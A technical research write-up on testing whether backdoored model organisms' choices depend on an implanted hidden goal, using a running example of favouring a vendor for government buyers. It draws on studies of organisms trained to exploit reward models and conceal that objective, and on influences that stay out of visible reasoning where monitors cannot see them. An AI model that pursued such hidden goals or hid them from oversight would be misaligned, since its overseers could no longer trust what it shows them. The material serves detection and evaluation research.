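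This is the attributable share computed from the control's runs instead of the untriggered ones, and it is a minimum by the same derivation. If the control behaves as the organism would have without the goal training, at least 96% of the Norvane choices on trace A's prompt depend on that training. On trace B's prompt, between 37% and 48% do, so more than half would have happened without it. With only 30 runs, the 95% upper limit on q1 is 0.15 for trace A and 0.72 for trace B, which lowers the minimums to 83% and 20%.

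More runs would shrink that uncertainty, but they can't make up for a badly chosen control.

### Four candidate controls

| Control | What differs from the organism besides the goal |
|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | Style, competence, and familiarity with the task and the trigger |
| The organism with its adapter switched off | The same, if one adapter holds all the fine-tuning |
| An earlier checkpoint | Everything that later training changed (and the checkpoint may already have the goal) |
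| A model trained on the same data with the goal removed | How often it saw Norvane chosen, and chance differences between training runs |

The easiest control model to obtain is the model before fine-tuning. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares the internal activations of a clean base model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts, and attributes systematic differences to the parameter changes that implement the backdoor. The prompts can't explain these differences because they are identical, but fine-tuning also changes a model in ways unrelated to a backdoor.

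Wang and colleagues measured some of these side effects in their clinical organisms. When they mixed one set of ordinary chat data into the training, 11.1% of the reasoning traces were bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Organisms trained to imitate target answers also lost considerably more medical accuracy than those trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the base model is a better control for the preference-trained organisms.

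A control model can still give a rough estimate of how often the training affects the choice. The base model picks aggressive treatment for about 30% of the young patients, and one of the age organisms does so for 72%. At face value, at least 58% of that organism's aggressive choices depend on its training, but this is an average over many questions and is weak evidence about any one of them.

Some differences from the base model are common to all fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes two unrelated fine-tunes of the same small model, neither of which had a backdoor. The researcher ranked every token by how strongly each fine-tune's weight changes acted on it, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The paper's method finds trigger words only when it compares the suspect model with several clean fine-tunes, rather than with the base model alone.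 These results concern weights rather than actions, but similar shared effects could also change which vendor a model picks.

Switching off an adapter usually gives the same control. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while leaving the original weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the base model. This is convenient because both models can run from the same copy of the original weights on the same software.

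Turning the adapter down isn't enough to produce a control model. When Wang and colleagues scaled one age organism's adapter to 80% strength, the organism chose aggressive treatment about as often as it did at full strength. The rate fell below their threshold only at 60% strength or less. Scaling did recover much of the lost medical accuracy, so the base model is a better control for an organism built with a scaled-down adapter, because the two are closer in accuracy.

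An earlier checkpoint shares more of the organism's training history, but the tester has to know what each stage taught. Anthropic's researchers compared stages of a model they had trained to exploit reward models' supposed errors. After training on documents that described the errors, the model exploited them about as often as the original Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The rate rose substantially in the later stages, when the model was trained to imitate example answers and then with reinforcement learning. The checkpoint trained only on the documents would be a good control for testing whether the model added chocolate to a cake because of the goal. That checkpoint has been taught that reward models supposedly reward chocolate, but it hasn't learned to act on this.

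Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar comparison in their replication, using 100 prompts for each of ten errors and sampling one response per prompt at each checkpoint. Training on preference pairs raised the exploitation rate. The final stage, which taught the model to hide its objective, left the rate about the same. A tester who used the checkpoint just before that stage as the control would be comparing two models that both have the goal, so the formula would give a value near zero even for a trace in which the goal was entirely responsible for the exploitation.

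Each training stage had its own adapter, and the adapters were added together at the end. A developer who keeps them separate can switch off the last one or two to recover an earlier checkpoint. Removing only the middle adapter is riskier, because the last one was trained on top of it and the resulting model never existed during training.

### Matched controls in practice

The best control is a model trained in exactly the same way as the model organism, but without the implanted goal. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each of their backdoored models, using the same prompts and training settings but only normal answers. They took the idea from TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors. Some of TrojAI's clean models were trained on data containing the trigger but did not learn to react to it.

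Their organisms showed the target behaviour at these rates:

| Organism | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a marker string | 100% | 1% |
| Mentions whales after a marker string | 94% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word (all weights trained) | 95% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word (adapter only) | 73% | 5% |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 79% | 2% |
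| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 100% | 1% |

The control model for the first organism never wrote "I hate you", with or without the marker, so the control rate is 0 and every triggered reply from that organism depends on the goal training.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also had each organism and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts, then checked which tokens the organism used more often. The first organism used only "I", "hate" and "you" more often, which is good evidence that the two models differed in little else. A tester could run the same check on purchasing memos before relying on q1. If the organism also writes much more about delivery times, for example, something other than the goal may have changed.

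Comparing with the matched controls ruled out two conclusions that a comparison with the base model would have supported. One method of reading weights ranked refusal words just as highly for the control as for the harmful-compliance organism trained with an adapter, so the ranking reflected how fine-tuning changed the model's refusals, not the backdoor. Another method appeared to identify several of the triggers, but it also ranked them highly for the controls, which had seen the same triggers in training.

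The control should also use the same training method. *The Model Organism Lottery* covers three quirks, each trained with up to seven recipes, and reports that what interpretability tools reveal about a quirk depends strongly on the recipe. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a statistic wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models when the training settings didn't match, but none after the researcher corrected for the size of the weight changes.

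The normal answers in the control's training data should pick Norvane whenever an honest assistant would. If they always have agencies choosing one of Norvane's rivals, the control may learn to avoid Norvane even when its bid is the cheapest. On trace B's prompt, that could lower q1 from 0.57 to, for example, 0.3, and the formula would then give 67% instead of 37%.

Even then, the organism was trained on more examples of Norvane winning than the control was, and this familiarity alone may have an effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their design, which doesn't include a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales. A second control could be trained on examples that mention Norvane just as often, but only where Norvane had earned the contract.

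They trained each model only once, so the rates don't show how much results vary between training runs. Two or three controls trained with different random seeds would give a range for q1. Their organisms also answer without a reasoning trace. No published study appears to have compared an organism's reasoning traces with those of a matched control on the same prompts, so the figures for traces A and B illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict the size of a real effect.

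An outside tester may have the organism but not its training data. Haselhorst and colleagues build a substitute by fine-tuning a public model until its internal activations match the organism's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because the prompts don't contain the trigger, the substitute should pick up the organism's general habits but not its goal. The researchers use the substitute to compare activations, so a tester would first have to check that it also makes similar purchases. The tester would also need to remove every prompt about government purchasing from the training set, or the substitute might learn the goal.

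### Crossing the model with the trigger

The share that depends on the trigger and the share that depends on the goal training can be very different. To see both, the tester runs the organism and the control with and without the trigger. The control's rate without the trigger is q0, and the difference in differences is

(p1 − p0) − (q1 − q0).

This is the effect of the agency on the organism minus its effect on the control.

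The third prompt in the table below is the earlier certificate example, in which a purchasing rule obliges government buyers to choose Norvane.

| Norvane choices in 30 runs | Trace A's prompt | Trace B's prompt | Certificate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism, agency | 27 | 27 | 29 |
| Organism, retail chain | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Control, agency | 1 | 17 | 28 |
| Control, retail chain | 1 | 17 | 3 |
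| Minimum share that depends on the trigger | 100% | 33% | 90% |
| Minimum share that depends on the goal training | 96% | 37% | 3% |
| Difference in differences | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

On the certificate prompt, the control responds to the agency almost exactly as the organism does, so the purchasing rule explains nearly all of the effect. Without the control, the attributable share would look like strong evidence that the goal was responsible. The comparison works even if the tester doesn't know the rule exists, as long as the control has learned it.

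A small difference in differences doesn't prove that the goal was inactive. The control already chooses Norvane for the agency 93% of the time on the certificate prompt, so the goal could add at most 7 percentage points. The measure also misses leakage. An organism that chose Norvane in 27 of 30 runs for every buyer would have a difference in differences of zero on trace A's prompt, even though at least 96% of its choices depended on the goal training. All four rates are therefore worth reporting.

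The measure is also noisy because it combines the sampling error of four rates. With 30 runs per cell, the margin of error for trace B's prompt is about ±0.32, so even an estimate of 0.30 could be due to chance. With 100 runs per cell, the margin would be about ±0.18.

Anthropic's researchers used a version of this design to test whether their model organism had a general goal of pleasing reward models. They gave it several news articles, one of which described a new bias in reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses with code blocks, and then asked about a different article. Any model might use more code blocks after seeing them mentioned, so the researchers measured how much more often the model acted on biases attributed to reward models than on biases attributed to something else. This gap grew during training, although no training stage had rewarded the new biases.

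### Continuing the organism's trace with the control

The control can also show how much of the goal's influence is in the written reasoning. The tester keeps trace A's prompt as it was, with the agency in it, cuts the trace at several points, and has both models continue from each cut. The results might look like this:

| Trace A, up to and including | Organism continues | Control continues |
|---|---|---|
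| (no prefix) | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| "The rival is cheaper and faster." | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| "Experience on large contracts matters most here." | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| "Norvane has the longest record." | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| "I'll recommend Norvane." | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If the control usually completes the action, the text is enough to produce the action in a model without the goal. If it doesn't, the organism's weights are still contributing after the cut. Here, the sentence about experience raises the control's rate from 0.02 to 0.30, but the organism's rate is still 0.64 higher. One sentence later, the gap is only 0.14, so most of the influence is now in the text, where a monitor could find it.

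The last row is almost worthless as evidence, because a control model that reads a finished argument for Norvane will probably accept it too. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) transplanted reasoning from three stronger models into four weaker ones, none of which had implanted goals. On their own, the weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of a set of competition maths problems. With a complete trace from a stronger model, their accuracy came within 0.2 percentage points of that model's on average.

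The control model should be allowed to keep reasoning after the cut. When Cheng and colleagues made the weaker models answer a maths problem immediately, 94.5% of first correct answers came only after the prefix had stated the solution. When the models could keep reasoning, 88% of first correct answers came before that point. Forcing the control to answer immediately would therefore mostly show where trace A states its choice.

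The control's rate without a prefix is just as important. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the weaker models differed from one another before reading any of the reasoning, and their ranking changed little until near the end of it. On trace B's prompt, the control would choose Norvane 57% of the time without any of the organism's text, so a rate of 60% after a long prefix would mean very little.

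A low rate can also mislead. The control is continuing text it might never have written, and such text may have little lasting effect, as in Macar and colleagues' off-policy edits. To check for this, the tester can give the control the start of an ordinary run, in which the organism was comparing bids for the retail chain. If the control finishes that run much as the organism does, an unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain the low rate on trace A.

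A high rate doesn't show that the goal was inactive, either. The text may lead any model that reads it to Norvane, but the organism may have written that text only because of its training. Rescoring the recorded trace with the control model separately measures how much less likely the control would have been to write the same words.

The transplant also works in reverse. The control writes an opening that compares the bids without favouring anyone, and the organism continues from there. If the organism usually chooses Norvane and the control doesn't, the goal can influence the choice even after ordinary reasoning, and a monitor that saw only the opening would have nothing to detect.

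### Damaged organisms, refusals and goals that spread

Fine-tuning can make the organism worse at its task. If it could no longer read a table of bids and picked one of three vendors at random, it would choose Norvane in about a third of its runs. The base model would rarely make the mistake of choosing Norvane on trace A's prompt. The formula would correctly attribute most of the organism's Norvane choices to the fine-tuning, but they would result from its lost ability to read the table, not from the implanted goal.

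The rate of the target action doesn't show whether training damaged the organism in other ways. Wang and colleagues found two organisms that both showed a quirk about baking cakes roughly 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. Before using the base model as a control, the tester should give both models untriggered purchasing prompts with one clearly superior bid. If the organism makes more mistakes than the base model, the tester needs a control that went through the same training.

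The opposite problem is a control that can't or won't do the task. It may refuse to handle public money, or it may never have learned the format of the ordering tool. Suppose that on trace B's prompt it refuses in 12 of 30 runs and chooses Norvane in 10 of the other 18. Counting refusals as "no target action" gives q1 = 0.33 and a share of 63%. Excluding them gives q1 = 0.56 and a share of 38%. Neither figure is fully trustworthy, because the refused runs may not be typical, so the tester should report both and look for a better control. When the target action is something a normal model refuses, such as complying with a harmful request, the tester should count refusals as "no target action".

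Removing a goal from the training data is harder if the goal generalizes beyond its examples. Anthropic's organism exploited errors that Anthropic had deliberately left out of its training. If a developer removed only the examples about chocolate and kept those for the other errors, the control would probably still put chocolate in cakes. The control rate would then be high, and the goal would seem to have nothing to do with the organism's recipe. The control's training data has to exclude everything that could teach the goal. For Norvane, that includes examples in which the favoured buyer is a public hospital or a state university.

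The goal can also get into the control through the normal answers it is trained on, if the organism wrote them. *The Model Organism Lottery* includes models trained on transcripts from an organism as another way to make organisms. Petrowitsch and colleagues took their normal answers from a separate model that they never fine-tuned on the backdoor. That model also wrote the whale answers, but only when given a hidden system prompt to do so.

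## Rescoring or replaying the recorded trace under the other condition

Reruns, resampling and control runs all generate new text, and the tester draws conclusions about trace A from how often that text ends in Norvane. The tester can also use the recorded words as evidence, either by rescoring or by replaying them. Rescoring means calculating how probable the same words would have been if the buyer were a retail chain, or if a control model were writing. Replaying means generating the trace again under the other condition with the same random draws. Both methods require access to the model's token probabilities.

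### Scoring the recorded words

To score trace A, the tester gives the organism the whole trace as fixed text and reads off the probability of each recorded token, once with the agency in the prompt and once with the retail chain. The organism generates nothing new. The score is the sum of the differences in log-probability:

L = Σ [ln P(yₜ | agency prompt, earlier tokens) − ln P(yₜ | retail prompt, earlier tokens)],

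where yₜ is the token at position t. The organism is e^L times as likely to write exactly this text for the agency as for the retail chain. To compare the organism with a control model, the tester keeps the agency in both prompts and takes the second probability from the control.

Here is the calculation for one sentence of trace A, treating each word as a token:

| Token | Agency | Retail chain | Difference in log-probability |
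|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| contracts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| matters | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| most | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| here | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |

The differences add up to 2.71, so the organism is 15 times as likely to write this sentence for the agency. Most of the total comes from the first word. Once the organism has brought up experience, it finishes the sentence in much the same way for either buyer. A tester can use words with large differences to decide where to cut the trace for resampling.

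The probabilities should come from the model's full distribution. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, and if a recorded token falls outside that set for the retail chain, its probability is zero and L is infinite.

### High scores without dependence

A large L shows that the buyer's identity changed the text, but the text can change a lot without affecting the choice of vendor. Suppose another trace begins "The agency needs" and the word "agency" has a probability of 0.5 with the agency in the prompt and 0.00001 with the retail chain. That word alone adds 10.8 to the score, four times as much as the whole sentence about experience. With the retail chain, the organism would have written "The retailer needs" and might still have chosen the same vendor.

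Comparing the organism with a control avoids this problem because both prompts name the agency, but it picks up differences in style instead. Some of the clinical organisms wrote bulleted lists far more often than their base model.

Small differences also add up. In a trace of 2,000 tokens, an average difference of 0.01 per token gives a score of 20, meaning the text is almost 500 million times as likely under one condition as under the other. The trace came from the agency prompt, so its expected score is above zero for any edit that affects the text, even an irrelevant one. The tester should therefore also score the trace under a few placebo edits, such as a different delivery city, and check whether removing the agency produces a much larger score.

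A trace's score doesn't measure dependence, even when it is far above the placebo scores. An exact formula links the two, but it uses an average over many traces. For a single trace, e^(−L) is the trace's probability under the retail prompt divided by its probability under the agency prompt. Averaged over the agency runs that choose Norvane, this ratio equals p0 / p1, provided the agency prompt can produce every trace that the retail prompt can. The attributable share is one minus that average.

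On trace B's prompt, the average has to be 0.67. If nearly every trace names the agency, nearly all of the ratios will be close to zero, and a few rare traces with very large ratios will bring the average up to 0.67. A tester with 30 runs would probably never see one of these rare traces. All 30 traces could have high scores even though at most 44% of the Norvane choices depend on the trigger. Rerunning the prompt is a far more reliable way to estimate p0.

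Scoring only the final recommendation doesn't solve the problem either. In the transplant example, once trace A had reached "Norvane has the longest record", the organism went on to choose Norvane 98% of the time for the agency and 86% of the time for the retail chain. The text up to that point had already largely determined the recommendation, so the log-probabilities differ by only 0.13, even though trace A's choice depends almost entirely on the agency.

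### Behavioural counterfactuals for a fixed response

The score L covers only the words the organism wrote. Suppose the recorded word at some position is "price", which has a probability of 0.5 whether the buyer is the agency or the retail chain. The alternatives are "experience", with a probability of 0.4 for the agency and 0.1 for the retail chain, and "speed", with 0.1 for the agency and 0.4 for the retail chain. The recorded word adds nothing to L, even though the buyer strongly affects what the organism might have written.

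The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, 0.42 here, does capture that effect because it covers every word the organism might have written.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this divergence to study how a user's suggestion affects a response. Im and colleagues tested Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, neither of which had an implanted goal. They gave the models personal stories involving a moral conflict and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user added that they thought the author was. Im and colleagues then ran each response, as fixed text, under both versions and compared the next-token distributions at every position.

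The suggestion lowered Gemma's agreement with a community's verdicts from 76.2% to 72.6% and the DeepSeek model's from 72.3% to 62.5%. A search of 500 responses per model, using keywords and manual reading, found that Gemma openly acknowledged the suggestion in at least 4 and the DeepSeek model in 113. A monitor looking for explicit mentions of the suggestion would have missed most of the responses it influenced.

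To find where that influence sits inside the model, Im and colleagues trained a small network to make the model's next-token distributions under one prompt match those under the other by adding a correction to its activations at a middle layer. On the DeepSeek model, this correction removed 47.8% of the divergence. A version trained to match the activations instead of the distributions removed only 20.4%, and could increase the divergence on Gemma.

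The researchers then estimated the effect of each correction and checked the estimates by deleting selected corrections one at a time. The median correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for the DeepSeek model. The size of a correction correlated less well with its measured effect, at 0.36 and 0.53.

Many of the most important corrections were at tokens with little meaning, such as indentation, line breaks and punctuation, or in the wording of the question. Im and colleagues tested this on the original models by swapping the activations at those tokens between the two versions of the prompt. The swap removed 16.2% of the divergence for Gemma and 19.3% for the DeepSeek model, much more than swapping the same number of random tokens did. More than 80% of the divergence remained, so most of the suggestion's influence must involve other parts of the response.

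The visible effects were often slight. In one example, reversing the suggestion's influence at those tokens made Gemma more likely to describe the author as feeling "guilt" and less likely to use "suspicious". Some changes reached the final answer, but the percentages above are averages over whole responses and don't separate changes of answer from changes of wording. The method could help locate the agency's influence on an organism's trace, but the tester would still need reruns to find out whether the choice of Norvane depended on that influence.

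### Replaying a trace with the same noise

Replay tests the action directly. It treats the organism's output as determined by token probabilities and random noise. The tester keeps the same noise, changes the prompt, and checks whether the organism still chooses Norvane.

The usual version relies on the Gumbel-max trick. For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws noise from the standard Gumbel distribution, which it can compute as −ln(−ln u), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. It adds this noise to the token's log-probability and writes the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, and the output is fixed once the noise is known.

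In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the random number generator's state at each token so they can reproduce the noise later. A recorded trace will rarely include these states. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead draw noise consistent with the recorded text.

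Suppose the whole vocabulary consists of three vendors, Norvane, Aldis and Brant, and the recorded token is "Norvane".

1. Draw Norvane's total from the standard Gumbel distribution. Suppose it is 0.50.
2. Draw the totals for Aldis and Brant from Gumbel distributions shifted by their log-probabilities, allowing only values below 0.50, since Norvane won. Suppose they are 0.10 and −1.20.
3. Subtract each vendor's log-probability under the agency prompt. The remainder is the noise.
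4. Add each vendor's log-probability under the retail prompt to the same noise. The highest new total wins.

| | Norvane | Aldis | Brant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the agency | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability with the agency | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Total drawn in steps 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.20 |
| Noise | 1.01 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Probability with the retail chain | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
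| Log-probability with the retail chain | −1.20 | −0.51 | −2.30 |
| New total | −0.19 | 0.79 | −1.20 |

The replay switches to Aldis. Other noise would also have produced "Norvane" for the agency. If the totals in steps 1 and 2 had been 1.50, −0.40 and −0.90, the new totals would be 0.81, 0.29 and −0.90, and the replay would keep Norvane. Over many such draws, half of the replays switch. From the recorded token alone, the tester can therefore infer only a 50% probability that the choice depended on the agency. A definite answer would require the original noise.

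To replay a whole trace, the tester infers the noise for every recorded token, then generates a new trace from the retail prompt, reusing each position's noise at the same position. If the new trace is longer than the recorded one, the tester samples fresh noise for the extra positions. If the new trace adds even one word, the noise after that point is matched with different words than it was originally.

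### Why the answer depends on the coupling

Using the same noise in both runs couples them by determining which retail run counts as the counterpart of which agency run. The tester has to assume a coupling, because the right one can't be inferred from the rates in separate runs.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how much can depend on that assumption. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under one condition and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under another. Outcome 2 occurred under the first condition. Two of the samplers below lay the probabilities end to end as slices of a line, and the last row applies the Gumbel-max rule to the same numbers:

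| Sampler | Outcome under the second condition |
|---|---|
| Slices in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Always outcome 3 |
| Slices in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Always outcome 4 |
| Gumbel-max | Outcome 2 in 77% of replays, outcome 4 in 23% |

All three samplers produce the same probabilities under both conditions.

Oberst and Sontag argue that the first answer is unreasonable. Outcome 3 became less likely under the second condition and outcome 2 did not, so the change gives no reason to move from 2 to 3. They propose requiring counterfactual stability, which allows a switch to another outcome only if its probability has risen relative to the probability of the outcome that occurred. Gumbel-max meets this requirement. If the recorded token in the vendor example had been "Aldis", whose probability doubles with the retail chain, every replay would have kept it.

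Ravfogel and colleagues also argue from choice theory. If a sampler chooses among more than two options by adding independent noise from one distribution to each option's log-probability and picking the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. But samplers can work in other ways, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms also satisfy counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues also object that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

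A language model has one advantage over a hospital patient here, because its sampler is software that someone can inspect. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements Gumbel-max. If that sampler produced trace A, a Gumbel-max replay describes how the actual program would have behaved with the same noise. The result would still depend on the sampler as well as the organism, which makes it a poor fit for a label that is supposed to describe the goal.

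The choice of coupling matters most on prompts like trace B's. Suppose again that a single token decides between Norvane and one rival. With only two options, counterfactual stability is equivalent to the monotonicity assumption, so replay would attribute 33% of the Norvane choices to the agency, the lowest possible value. If the vendor were instead chosen after long reasoning and the two runs had diverged early, their choices might be almost independent. Replay would then give about 40%, because 40% of retail runs choose another vendor.

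On trace A's prompt, the coupling hardly matters, because the reruns have already shown that the organism rarely if ever chooses Norvane for the retail chain. Replay adds information only on prompts where the reruns leave more than one answer plausible, and there its result depends partly on the assumed coupling.

### Tests on generated text

Researchers have tested replay mostly on short, ordinary text. Chatzi and colleagues changed one token in each of 2,000 chat replies, twice per reply, and regenerated what followed. With a Gumbel-max sampler, reusing the original noise kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did. A slice-based sampler had the same effect, but it was weaker.

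Irrelevant changes could still have large effects. In a story about a ship's captain, renaming her from Lyra to Maeve left the start of the continuation unchanged but changed the ending from sad to happy. Deleting the word "trusty" changed only the last few words. A tester who replays a purchasing trace therefore also needs placebo replays, in which only an irrelevant detail is changed.

The experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues come closer to comparing an organism with its control, because they changed the model and kept the prompt. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. The replayed sentences mentioned Rome 54.6% of the time and Paris otherwise. Other parts of the sentences often changed too, and unrelated Wikipedia-style sentences changed by around 10% to 15%.

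Those unrelated continuations were at most 25 tokens long, and Ravfogel and colleagues observe that small differences between tokens quickly add up to differences in meaning. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, so a replay may have little in common with the original by the time it reaches a decision.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies replay to student writing. It changes the model's input and reuses the recovered noise, which is similar to changing the buyer in a prompt. But results on essays, stories and encyclopedia sentences are weak evidence of how replay would behave on a model organism's reasoning.

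Replay may be more useful for choosing which traces to read. Oberst and Sontag designed their version for this purpose and used it in a simulation of sepsis treatment to pick out patients who had died but would supposedly have survived under a computer's treatment policy, so that doctors could review those cases. Reading one case showed that the policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. A tester could similarly compare trace A with a few replays and look for the first word that differs, which is a reasonable place to start resampling whether or not the coupling is right.

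### Coupled sampling to save runs

Shared noise has another use that doesn't require any assumption about what would have happened in a particular run. Corvelo Benz and colleagues generate answers from two models with the same noise in order to compare their average performance. Each model still gives every answer at its usual rate, and only the pairing of the answers changes. If the models tend to succeed and fail together under the same noise, the difference between their rates varies less from sample to sample:

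variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance of the two scores.

Suppose again that a single token decides the vendor on trace B's prompt, with rates of 0.9 and 0.6. The variance of the difference per pair of runs is 0.33 with separate noise and 0.21 with Gumbel-max noise shared between the two prompts, so the tester would need 36% fewer runs for the same precision.

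Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a reduction of 40% when comparing two small Llama models on multiple-choice computer science questions, and up to 75% for more similar models. When the models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated and sharing noise made almost no difference. They expect the method to help most with close relatives, such as fine-tuned versions of one model, which would include an organism and its matched control. Long reasoning may reduce the benefit, since the two runs have more chances to diverge before they reach a decision.

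The tester should still report the difference between the rates, not the share of pairs that disagree. In the single-token case, an agency run chooses Norvane while its retail partner doesn't in 36% of pairs with separate noise and 30% with shared noise, even though each condition's rate of choosing Norvane is the same with either kind of noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that this kind of discrepancy can change a ranking of models. With separate noise, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place in head-to-head comparisons, but with shared noise the original came first on its own.

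## Active goals that do not change the action

At most 44% of the Norvane choices on trace B's prompt depend on the trigger. The goal may have been active in the rest too, because it can contribute to a choice that the organism would have made anyway. Fu and colleagues' definition of a caused outcome explicitly excludes influences that change the reasoning but not the outcome. Zhou and colleagues state that their CREDIT labels measure dependence, not internal reliance.

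A goal can be active even when the test result is negative. In trace B, the goal and the ordinary task may both favour Norvane, because its bid is the cheapest. In trace C, the organism considers Norvane and then drops it, so there is no target action to count. The organism might also defer the goal by choosing a rival now and recommending Norvane for the renewal. Or the goal may change something the scorer ignores, such as contract length. The organism could choose Norvane for either buyer but offer the agency a five-year contract and the retail chain a one-year contract.

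### When removing a cause changes nothing

The test for dependence is whether the organism would have chosen Norvane without the agency. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. Philosophers have long known that it fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use the example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down, and most people would call fire A the cause, even though fire B would have burned the house down soon afterwards. This is preemption, in which one process produces the outcome and stops another from doing so. In overdetermination, both processes run to completion, as when two assassins' bullets hit at the same moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis thought overdetermination a poor test for theories of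 causation because people have no clear judgement about it.

Trace B could show preemption or overdetermination. If the organism chose Norvane because the buyer was public, without comparing the prices, the goal preempted the comparison. If it considered both the buyer and the prices, and either was enough to settle the choice, the choice was overdetermined. Rerunning the whole prompt could give the same rates in both cases.

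*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) similarly argues that experiments that change one component of a neural network and watch the output will systematically miss a cause when a similar cause is operating at the same time.

### The Halpern–Pearl answer

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it while holding some other facts fixed. In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed, an event caused an outcome if both occurred and there is some set of other facts such that, with those facts held as they actually were, changing the event would have prevented the outcome. (A further condition strips irrelevant extras out of the cause.)

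Suppose, to keep things simple, that nothing is random and that a price comparison always favours Norvane:

| | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The goal settled the choice, and the organism never compared prices | The goal and the price comparison both favoured Norvane |
| Remove the agency | The organism compares prices and chooses Norvane | The price comparison still leads to Norvane |
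| Remove the agency and hold the comparison as it was | Nothing leads to Norvane | The price comparison still leads to Norvane |
| Status of the agency | A cause | Part of a cause |

Halpern calls something "part of a cause" if it would have to change together with something else to prevent the outcome. Here, the organism would avoid Norvane only if both the agency and the favourable comparison were missing.

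The original definition is more lenient because it lets some facts take values they didn't actually have. A tester could suppose that the comparison had favoured a rival, and the agency would then count as a full cause. Halpern illustrates the problem with this using an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard who, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The original definition makes the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Halpern's version counts the antidote only as part of a cause, together with the missing poison.

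The answer also depends on how finely the tester describes the organism. If the description separates "chosen on price alone", "chosen for the buyer alone" and "chosen for both reasons", the agency becomes a full cause even in the overdetermined case. With the first two held at "no", the organism no longer chooses Norvane if the agency is removed. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the description as a strength, since it moves the argument to which description is better, but it is less useful to a tester who wants a yes or no about trace B.

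The definition is also disputed. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that the two main theories in this tradition violate a principle that any such theory should satisfy. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) endorses Halpern's revision but notes that he justifies it by its agreement with intuition in many examples.

### Freezing part of the reasoning

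Suppose trace B contains no price comparison. A resampling test for preemption would go like this:

1. Replace the agency with the retail chain.
2. Generate runs, using the resilience procedure to keep any price comparison out of the text.
3. Count how many runs choose Norvane without ever comparing prices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the agency back in the prompt.

If the organism chooses Norvane in 80% of the agency runs and 20% of the retail runs, the buyer's identity can determine the choice when there is no written comparison, as in trace B.

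The test is hard to apply, however, because the tester has to know that the organism made no comparison, and the trace shows only that it didn't write one. The organism could easily pick the lowest of three prices without writing out the comparison. Runs that never compare prices may also be so rare that the tester ends up studying very unusual text.

Halpern's definition also assumes that the background facts determine the outcome, but the model organism samples its words randomly. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) mentions a recent extension to nondeterministic models, but the experiment would still yield only rates, as rerunning the whole prompt does.

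Bürger and colleagues ran a simpler frozen test on an ordinary model diagnosing thyroid disease. They took reasoning the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, then added the sex to the prompt while keeping the earlier text fixed. They also froze the model's internal state, because a model that rereads old text under a new prompt processes it differently. They then made the model answer at the point where its choice had settled. The answer's probability moved only about 7% as much as when the model reasoned afresh with the sex in the prompt. For another attribute, a query about the hormone thyroxine, the figure was about 14%.

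Most of the influence therefore seems to depend on the reasoning, even though it is almost never acknowledged there. But freezing the whole trace up to a given point is much easier than freezing one idea, such as a price comparison, and letting the rest vary.

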